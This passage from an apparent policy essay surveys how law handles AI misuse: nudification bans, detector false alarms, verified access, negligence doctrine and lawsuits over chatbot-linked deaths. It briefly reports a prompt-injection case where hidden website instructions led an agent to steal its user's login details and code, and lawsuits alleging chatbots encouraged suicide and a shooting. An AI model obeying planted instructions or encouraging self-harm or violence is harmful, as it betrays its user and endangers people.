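NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day its ban took effect. The one site that appeared to have gone operated under Estonian law. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping the spread of such tools, and it can threaten fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global annual turnover.

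A first-day count cannot show that the ban has failed, but it does show that the sites' owners did not expect enforcement soon. About five in six visits to the sites come from outside the EU, so an owner also based outside it could lose every EU customer and stay in business.

American enforcement has also started with letters. In May the FTC warned 12 nudify websites to comply with the Take It Down Act, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC said it had made no formal finding against the recipients, but it complained that they gave people no way to request the removal of images on their sites. That complaint works against a site that displays its users' creations, but a site that sends each fake privately to the customer who ordered it could adopt a perfect removal process and continue making fakes.

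The clearest example of a site closing came before most of these rules applied. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with 12 million monthly users in late 2023, began blocking British visitors in April 2024, when legislation had only been proposed. It closed in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" stopped working with it. Journalists had been investigating the site, and the US Congress had passed the Take It Down Act the week before, so it is impossible to say how much the law contributed. The case suggests that legal risk can influence the suppliers a site depends on, even when its owner is hard to reach.

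Nobody has shown whether Grok's users moved to other services when xAI restricted it. There were plenty of alternatives according to the October figures, but there is no comparable count from before January to compare them with. British children reported more suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, but we can't use that rise to judge the British ban on supplying the tools, because the ban came into force only at the end of that period.

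### Wrongful removals and free speech

The American removal rule gives platforms a strong reason to remove images before checking whether the requests are valid. If a moderator thinks a request has a 10% chance of being valid, and that the FTC would penalise every mistake, leaving the image up has an expected cost of about $5,300. Removing it costs nothing, because the Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act gives the person who posted the image no way to contest the removal, and it sets no penalty for a false request.

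A dishonest removal request might target a performer's own work or a news photograph of police strip-searching a protester. The criminal offence excludes matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. The Act penalises platforms only for failing to "reasonably comply", so the FTC would probably not pursue an honest error. Victims of actual fakes need fast removal more than almost anything else, because strangers have more time to copy an image the longer it stays online. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline while adding an appeal and a penalty for dishonest requests.

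The free-speech objection has less force against the bans on making fakes and supplying tools. The EU's legislators accept that their ban interferes with freedom of expression, but say it is justified because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban allows a crude cartoon of a naked prime minister but not a convincing fake of her, even as satire. It is hard to think of a political point that requires such a fake.

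A developer testing whether its model can produce child abuse material may have to try generating some, which may be a crime. The EU's regulation addresses this by allowing legitimate testing where national law provides a defence.

### Always one harm behind?

Legislators can ban a harmful use by name only after somebody has thought of it. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, and the use of deepfakes for pornography was notorious within about a year. The United States passed a federal criminal law against this use in 2025, and the EU's ban began in December 2026. Women who became victims in the meantime had to rely on whatever privacy, harassment or copyright law their country had.

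Careful wording can keep a ban from going out of date. The Take It Down Act covers forgeries made by AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means", so it will apply to tools that nobody has invented yet. Describing the output works better here than describing the technology, because methods of faking nudes change every year. The AI Act also requires the Commission to keep the list of prohibited practices under review.

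The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that legislators ignored that review process and rushed the nudification ban into an unrelated package. It adds that European companies can still export systems they cannot sell at home. The complaint about haste has some merit, since the guidelines were still a draft when the ban began. But a slower process would have left the apps legal for longer, and legislators could hardly have doubted the harm.

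Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another ban when it had not enforced the rules it already had. The Grok case supports her doubt, because the Digital Services Act was in force throughout. But that law requires officials to argue whether a chatbot belongs to a platform and whether its risk assessment was adequate. The new ban makes the case against a site that advertises fake nudes much simpler. It makes less difference for a chatbot like Grok, because officials will still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

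### Which harms can a legislature name in advance?

Fake sexual images and child abuse material are the best candidates for a ban by name, because the output is recognisable and almost nobody has a legitimate use for it.

The law can also ban some careless practices by name. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams forbids arrests based on a face match alone, and a legislature could adopt the same rule nationwide. A court can forbid lawyers to cite a case they have not read. Neither rule requires anyone to understand how the software works. The practice behind Robodebt was harder to name in advance. A ban on averaging annual income would have prevented it, but few people would have thought to propose one before the government's lawyers raised the problem.

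The law can ban fraud by name but not the output used to commit it, because a ban on cloned voices would also stop a film studio from dubbing an actor with his permission. Prosecutors can charge the fraudster under existing law, but a government needs another basis for acting against the company whose software he used. Surveillance is similar. A statute can forbid a husband from secretly reading his wife's messages, but he may use the same program that a bank lawfully runs on its traders' emails.

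Uses of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons are the hardest to ban by name. Most legislatures have banned the attacks and the weapons themselves. They cannot list the AI requests that would help someone carry out an attack or build a weapon, because security staff and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers. A list of forbidden questions would obstruct legitimate work, and attackers could evade it by rephrasing their questions.

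## What counts as misuse of a model that can do almost anything?

A legislature that cannot list the forbidden requests needs a general idea of misuse. The oldest one comes from product law, which compares how people use a product with how its maker intended it to be used. A kitchen chair is for sitting on, but its maker should also expect people to stand on it to reach a shelf, so it has to bear their weight even if it carries a label warning against this. If someone hits another person with the chair, a court will normally hold the attacker responsible, not the maker.

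The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of both.

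The definitions work well for a narrow product. Suppose a firm sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A manager who has the program may well also use it to decide which staff to sack, so the firm should test for that use or prevent it. The firm needn't prepare for a doctor who uses the program to diagnose illness.

### When the maker names no purpose

Companies sell chatbots for writing, study, programming and much else, and so broad a purpose makes it hard to define misuse by either intended purpose or foreseeability. If the intended purpose is "writing", a blackmailer's letter falls within it and doesn't count as misuse. Among hundreds of millions of users, somebody will try almost anything, so the maker can foresee nearly every misuse. A law that required the maker to prevent them all would in effect ban the product, so a court has to decide how much prevention the word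 "reasonably" requires.

A company can make blackmail a misuse of its model by forbidding it in the terms of service. But letting a company define its product's purpose may also let it avoid its own legal duties. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and one way a system becomes high-risk is if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call it unsettled whether a provider can avoid those duties just by describing a purpose outside the list, however its customers use the system.

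The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, would close much of this gap. If a company presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, officials would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't help if the company's advertisements or examples promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many companies mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

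Suppose a company does exclude recruitment everywhere, but an employer still uses its chatbot to screen job applications. By changing the chatbot's purpose, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all a provider's duties once they apply in December 2027. CEE Legal Matters gives this example using Microsoft's Copilot, and quotes a lawyer who thinks the rule could be a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. The original provider would normally have to give the employer technical documents, a list of known weaknesses and access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it does not have to if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Developers therefore have good reason to exclude every consequential use, and an employer who ignores the exclusion must assess a system it knows little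 about.

These rules do little to stop criminals, because they cover areas where honest employers and officials can do harm, and crime is not one of them. The Act mostly disregards purpose when it regulates general-purpose models. It regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. Texas bases its AI law on intent, while California uses the size of the possible harm.

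### Two pairs of identical requests

An online shop hires a security researcher, who pastes the code of its payment page into a chatbot. She asks whether the code has a flaw that would expose card numbers, and asks for a short program to prove it. A thief who has obtained the same code makes the same request.

A novelist plotting her villain's search and a stalker looking for his former wife can both ask a model how to find a woman who has changed her name and moved to another city.

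### Intent, and the Texas law

Knowing people's intent would be enough to tell apart the two in each pair. But the conversation is poor evidence of intent, since the thief can say he is a researcher and the stalker can say he is writing a novel. Detectives may later find stolen card numbers on the thief's laptop, so intent is a good basis for punishing him. It is a weak basis for refusing his request, because the company that runs the chatbot has little more than his typed words when it decides whether to answer.

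The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. It prohibits developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. It also prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. So the intent that matters is mainly the company's. The Act does not make a developer liable just because "another person uses" its system in a prohibited way, though that person is subject to ordinary criminal law.

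This means honest developers don't have to guess what their users intend, but it also protects careless developers. Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot without checking how it responds to suicidal teenagers, and the chatbot encourages a boy to kill himself. The prohibition probably doesn't apply, even if the company was reckless, because it did not intend that result. The boy's parents cannot sue under the Act, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies. The attorney general must presume that the company used reasonable care unless he can show otherwise, and must give it 60 days to correct a violation before he sues. A violation that the company cannot correct carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

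The Act's rule on tools for making child abuse images and illegal deepfakes is even narrower, because it applies only to a developer whose "sole intent" is to produce them. The seller of a nudify app could add a feature for retouching ordinary photographs and argue that he had two intentions. The test in English law is instead what a reasonable person would think the tool is for, so the extra feature would help him less.

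### Capability

A capability test is based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it links to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Officials can apply such a test before a model has hurt anyone, which is necessary for a rule on catastrophic harms.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the EU's code of practice for these models. The code is voluntary, but developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. They must assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. They must also test the model with the tools it might have in real use, because a model that only describes an attack in a chat window may be able to carry it out as an agent, and leave a safety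 margin for what the tests could have missed.

A model that can find a flaw in a shop's code can find it for a researcher or a thief. Officials can use a model's capability to decide whether it needs safeguards, but not which customers should be refused. Capability also doesn't help them address stalking, because a model doesn't need to be advanced to explain how people trace one another.

The Act also defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the time. A model that matches the best of 2026 may fall well short of the best of 2028. An official reading the definition literally could then conclude that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before.

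Some proposals measure the size of the training run because it is easier to check than capability. Anthropic's June framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Until legislators added a capability threshold, a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt.

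### The size of the harm

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists autonomous cyberattacks and expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction among them.

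These figures are political choices. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 casualties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of the American bills, found that they set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. The European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to the environment.

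Anthropic used California's figures in a draft federal bill that it has been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. In California the figures help to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, whereas under Anthropic's draft they would limit the government's power to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be both foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group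 Encode complains that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

A law on catastrophes can leave smaller harms to other laws, and any threshold it sets will exclude cases just below it. This applies to the criticism in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently don't matter.

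The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. A terrorist might need a year to turn a model's advice into a usable virus, so the danger could be obvious when the model was released, even if the attack was still far off. If a judge refused to act until the attack was close, the terrorist would already have the advice. Anthropic's June framework was less demanding. One of its options would let an agency seek remedies after an evaluation had found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and it mentioned imminence only as a reason for temporary orders or a faster hearing.

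A test based on the size of the harm never covers the stalker, who may kill one woman. The thief might steal a few million dollars, also far below the threshold. If the same flaw were in software that runs hospitals across a country, an identical request could lead to a catastrophe, and the model might have no way to determine where else the code was in use. Small harms that add up don't count either, so ordinary AI fraud would fall outside California's definition whatever the yearly total.

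| Test | Researcher and thief | Novelist and stalker | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Separates them, usually after the theft | Separates them, usually after he has found her | Careless and reckless companies |
| Capability | Treats them alike | Allows both | Harm that needs no advanced model |
| Size of harm | Depends on who uses the flawed code | Allows both | Harm to one person, and small harms that add up |

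The tests suit different decisions. A court sentencing the thief needs to know what he intended, and an official choosing which models to inspect before release needs to know what they can do. The size of the possible harm helps determine how much inconvenience to innocent people is acceptable. These tests don't settle how a developer should respond to a request it has just received, and most large developers rely partly on automatic detectors for that decision.

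### Why most alarms are false

These figures are invented, but they show a problem with any detector of rare events. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |

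The detector raises about 105 false alarms for every true one, because innocent conversations are so much more common that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

The developer could make the detector require stronger evidence before it flags a conversation. If it caught only 60% of malicious conversations but wrongly flagged just 0.001% of innocent ones, it would produce 600 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. It would also miss 400 malicious conversations, compared with 50 before. Alternatively, the developer could check each of the original alarms with a second detector. If that detector kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, 855 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones would remain. That calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are likely to flag the security researcher's request for the same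 reason.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that people who misuse AI try to avoid detection, and that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Filters work best on a single dangerous request, so even a good one can miss harm spread across several. Over three days, a thief could ask one company's model to explain a payment page, another's to list common mistakes in such code, and a third's to write a small testing program, and no single conversation would reveal the plan.

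### What the false alarms cost

Reviewing 100,949 alarms at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, a full day's work for some 1,200 people. Nearly everything they read will be innocent, and much of it will be very private. A detector for violence will tend to flag a nurse asking about fatal doses, or a man describing his father's violence toward him. It may also flag a woman who asks how her former husband could trace her so that she can prevent it. Her question is nearly the same as one a stalker would ask, and she may not ask it if she thinks a stranger may read it. Whether the company should also warn the police about someone it has flagged depends on what reasonable care requires.

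The company could block the flagged conversations automatically, so that no person reads them, but this would refuse 105 innocent users for every malicious one. The policy is worthwhile only if stopping a malicious conversation prevents, on average, more than 105 times the harm of wrongly refusing an innocent one. If a wrongful refusal costs someone $20 in lost time, the malicious conversation has to threaten more than about $2,100 in harm. Fraud seems to exceed that threshold easily, since AI-related complaints to the FBI involved about $40,000 on average. But a swindler may turn to another chatbot. If refusing a swindler prevented a fraud only one time in twenty, each prevented fraud would have to save more than about $42,000, and the policy would narrowly fail.

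The same calculation gives a very different result for an engineered virus that could kill thousands of people. A legislature could accept many wrongful refusals in that case, provided that they made an attack less likely. It would therefore be a mistake to require the same accuracy of every detector. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. Asking the researcher a further question takes a minute of her time, while closing her account might lose her the contract with the shop.

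### Verified access

Verified access is a way to help the researcher without helping the thief. By default, the model refuses the most sensitive requests. A user who needs more access proves who she is and, in some schemes, where she works or what she does, and the company gives her a version that refuses less. The company can record how she uses it and withdraw her access if she breaks the rules. Laboratories already buy dangerous chemicals in much the same way.

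AI companies have tried this first in computer security. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams. In April it began offering approved defenders a model that refuses fewer security requests. The same month, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

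These schemes reduce false alarms, because a company no longer has to treat every question about a software flaw as equally suspicious. They also deter some criminals who don't want to identify themselves. But checking someone's identity doesn't reveal what they intend. A dishonest employee of a real security firm would pass, and so might a thief who has bought someone else's account. Attackers can also take over an honest user's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which instructions hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its user's login details and code. Anthropic's framework would require outsiders with access to less restricted models to maintain security in proportion to the danger, which would do more against theft and hijacking than against dishonest staff.

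Verification works much better for some professions than others. A hospital can confirm that it employs a virologist, but there is no register of novelists. Identity checks don't reveal intent, and a stalker can pass one, so requiring them for questions about tracing people would mainly create a record of who asked.

The schemes can also be unfair. A student who finds flaws in her spare time may do as much good as a bank's security team, but she has no employer to vouch for her. Someone in a poor country may lack documents that an American company recognises, and a small clinic may never learn that it could have applied. If large companies get the best defensive tools first, attackers will have more reason to target everyone else. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does too little to spread the benefits of agents fairly. AI companies also write the entry rules, and could use them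 to keep out a critic or a competitor. A government could require published criteria, prompt decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company. It could also limit how long a company keeps identity documents, since a leak linking real names to questions about viruses would hurt many innocent people.

### How much use to give up

Restricting what AI can do, or who may use it, usually prevents both some harm and some good. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this the "misuse-use tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They argue that such a restriction is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to restrict the capability. They also look at every step between a person's plan and the resulting harm, because it may be easier to intervene at a different step.

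By these standards, refusing all questions about how to trace people would be poor policy. It would obstruct novelists, women in hiding and lawyers looking for witnesses, and the stalker could still use a search engine. Laws against stalking and tighter controls on the sale of personal data would do more to protect his former wife. Detailed help with building a dangerous virus is a much better candidate for restriction. The harm could be enormous, punishment would come too late, and the few people with a good reason to ask mostly work for institutions that can vouch for them.

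The shop's code lies between these cases. Refusing to discuss it would hurt the researcher more than the thief if the thief had other tools, and shops would repair fewer flaws. A developer might explain the flaw to anyone and reserve the working attack program for verified users. The shop would then learn what to repair, and an unskilled thief would be slowed, although a skilled thief could write the program himself.

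Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model usually lacks. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an unpaid invoice, made dangerous by the link that the fraudster adds afterwards. Training could not make a model refuse to write phishing emails without also making it refuse to write invoices. The email provider can see the link, the sender's address and the thousands of identical messages, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

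The argument is convincing for emails and most other everyday tasks. It is weaker for abilities that few people need, because a model with very little knowledge of how to build viruses is safer no matter who uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of each view. They expect rules built around individual models or systems to miss many of the dangers that arise when companies deploy agents. But they also think the developers of the underlying models have far more power to prevent misuse than deployers do, because developers decide when to release a new ability and who gets it.

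A regulator who accepts both points has to look beyond the model's answers. For the payment page, that means asking whether the shop repairs the flaw promptly and whether banks notice a sudden run of purchases on its customers' cards. For a virus, it means asking what the model will explain and also whether the companies that make DNA to order check what they sell and to whom.

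## What does reasonable care require of an AI company?

In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, the question of how much a developer must do to prevent misuse usually comes to court as a civil negligence claim. The injured person must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, puts the standard of proof at a likelihood above 50%.

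### Duty

Duty is usually the easiest element of a negligence claim to establish. Modern American courts tend to recognise a general duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that frontier developers already owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage. That includes third parties who never agreed to any terms of service.

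The main exception is harm done by somebody else. A passer-by has no duty to stop a mugging. Courts rarely hold one person liable for another's crime unless the two had a special relationship, such as jailer and prisoner, or the defendant made the danger worse. A developer whose model writes a thief's attack program has contributed to the danger. If the model refuses and an employee reads the request, the developer has only learned of the danger and is much less clearly required to act.

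American developers have also tried to defend themselves with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from lawsuits over what their users publish. Choi doubted that it would apply, because the AI system writes the answer itself. Courts have since rejected this defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

### Breach and the Hand formula

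Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an appeal about a barge that broke loose and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. The test uses three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the test compares B with the expected harm the precaution prevents.

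Suppose a model could contribute to a $1 billion loss, and a round of safety testing costs $2 million. If the testing cuts the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.6%, it reduces the expected loss by 0.004 × $1 billion, or $4 million, and reasonable care requires it. If the testing cuts the chance only to 0.9%, it reduces the expected loss by $1 million, and the developer may skip it. The reduction in expected loss equals the cost of testing when the chance falls by 0.2 percentage points.

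The verdict therefore depends on a difference in risk of a few tenths of a percentage point, and hardly anyone has measured such a difference for an AI model. To tell a 1% risk from a 0.6% risk by counting accidents, at the usual standards of statistical confidence, a researcher would need about 7,800 model releases with the testing and as many without it. Far fewer frontier models exist. Laboratory trials can replace some of the counting, but even the biology trial with 153 novices was too small to give a clear answer.

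Juries seldom calculate whether the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Courts do consider all three factors, according to Fathom, an American AI policy group, and the formula helps to explain which evidence matters. An email in which an engineer proposes a cheap fix for a serious danger can be devastating in court, because it is evidence of both the danger and the low cost of preventing it.

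The burden of a precaution includes what users lose. A filter that refuses 105 innocent people for every criminal it stops imposes a heavy burden even if the software is free. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would cut off a widow who wanted to talk about her husband's death and a teenager looking for a helpline. A court should compare the company's conduct with a realistic alternative, such as shortening these conversations, showing them to a trained person or alerting a child's parents.

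The law holds a developer to the standard of a reasonable developer, regardless of its own skill. As Choi explains, an unpaid hobbyist who trains a model cannot plead ignorance of a common technique. But neither the hobbyist nor a large company has to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use.

### Industry custom and voluntary standards

Hand had already ruled that an industry cannot set its own standard of care. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and most tug companies didn't supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A chatbot company likewise can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors took the same risks with teenagers.

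Industry custom still counts as evidence, and it counts more heavily against a company that falls short of it than in favor of one that follows it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is persuasive evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that the standard was too low. A voluntary standard can therefore acquire legal force even if no legislature adopts it. If most frontier developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a developer that skips the tests will have to explain why.

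Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can prove carelessness by itself if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the eight cases in a motion to combine lawsuits over ChatGPT relied on this doctrine, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Courts have difficulty applying a vague standard. Choi points to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the thresholds to "human judgment". He suggests treating AI developers more like doctors, whom courts judge by the customary practices of their profession. A doctor is not negligent for following a respectable minority school of thought. A similar rule would let AI developers try different methods while the field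 is young. But medicine has hundreds of thousands of practitioners and its own professional bodies, whereas frontier AI has a handful of competing companies, whose shared practices may reflect competition more than judgement about safety.

Fathom objects to the whole process because people without technical training decide what was reasonable, and only after somebody has been hurt. A juror might have to judge in 2036 whether a company chose the right tests in 2026, and by then the answer may no longer be useful for current models. Detailed standards that experts revise every few months would reduce the problem. Companies could also learn from them in advance what to do, which they often can't learn from a jury's verdict about a single death.

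### Causation

The claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In cases of malicious use, this is a form of the marginal risk question. If a scammer could have written the same email with a rival's chatbot, or without AI, the missing safeguard did not cause the victim's loss.

A company can be careless under Hand's test even when no victim can prove that the carelessness caused her loss. Suppose a $1 million filter would prevent one in twenty of 10,000 frauds, each costing the victim $40,000. The filter would save $20 million, so a company that refuses to install it is careless. But each victim can show only a 5% chance that the filter would have saved her money, and she needs to show more than 50%, so the company would win all 10,000 cases. A regulator could fine the company for leaving out the filter without having to show whose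 money it would have saved.

The claimant must also show that the harm was not too remote, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. A user's crime can break the causal chain between the developer and the victim, but according to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to find that it does so only if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers publish reports about how criminals could misuse their models, so they will struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. Courts do not apply the rule consistently, though. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought such lawsuits socially undesirable, and states may disagree about AI in the same way.

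Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that had the person in their care. Families suing chatbot companies have to persuade a judge that a program designed to act as a confidant is closer to these exceptions. A developer can argue more plausibly that it could not have foreseen the harm if an AI agent caused it unprompted or if someone had altered a downloaded model.

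### Damage

Risky conduct does not support a negligence claim until someone suffers an injury that the law recognises. The clearest examples are bodily harm and property damage. Choi notes that courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss and for emotional distress without physical effects. These limits exclude much of the everyday harm from AI. A pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice suffers a financial loss, and a schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers distress. Both can sue the person responsible if they find him, but a negligence claim against the developer may fail because the law does not recognise the injury.

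Other branches of law cover some of these losses. In September 2025 the regional court in Frankfurt considered a doctors' association's complaint that an AI summary above Google's search results gave false information about a surgical procedure. The court accepted that false summaries could break competition law by obstructing doctors' business, but refused an injunction because it found this one accurate when read as a whole. Competition law could make Google correct a summary that hurts surgeons' business, but it does little for a patient who followed bad advice.

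### Four sets of lawsuits over deaths and violence

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a role-playing chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became dependent on the chatbot and that it drew him into sexual exchanges. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Fathom explains that the negligence claim could proceed because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the chatbot's risks and released it anyway. The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether it had been negligent.

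Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say the company could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations, because it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If that is true, it helps them show that OpenAI breached its duty of care, since a precaution a company already uses elsewhere is unlikely to be very burdensome.

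OpenAI's defence is mainly about causation. The company says that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The earlier suicidal thoughts may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but if he told the chatbot about them, they were also a reason to take more care. A jury would also want to know what ChatGPT said between those referrals, and whether OpenAI should have noticed that the advice was not working.

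In February 2026 a judge combined the Raine case with similar ones in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits there in October, including one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and expected them to join the combined cases. The litigation was ongoing on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

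The cases about shootings also involve a third party who never used the chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and a woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida has also opened a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting.

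On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's staff had already flagged her account. Seven families sued the company in April, claiming negligence and a defective product. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who were present, including students and teachers, sued in September. The province has sued too. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. The company asked again for dismissal on 7 December.

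| Case | Main allegation | Main defence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The company released a chatbot that it knew was risky | The chatbot's words are protected speech | Settled after the judge let the main claims proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations and did not | ChatGPT did not cause the death | Pending in San Francisco |
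| Florida State University suit | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI could not have known his plan | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI knew of the danger and did not tell the police | OpenAI had no duty to warn | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |

The claims about suicide and violence may have different outcomes. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit over a murder-suicide while the California state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that its knowledge may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot could affect suicidal teenagers would not necessarily show that it expected a shooting.

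Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states filed their own suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state that sues over misleading claims may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. But penalties paid to a state may not compensate the families.

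### Must a company warn the police?

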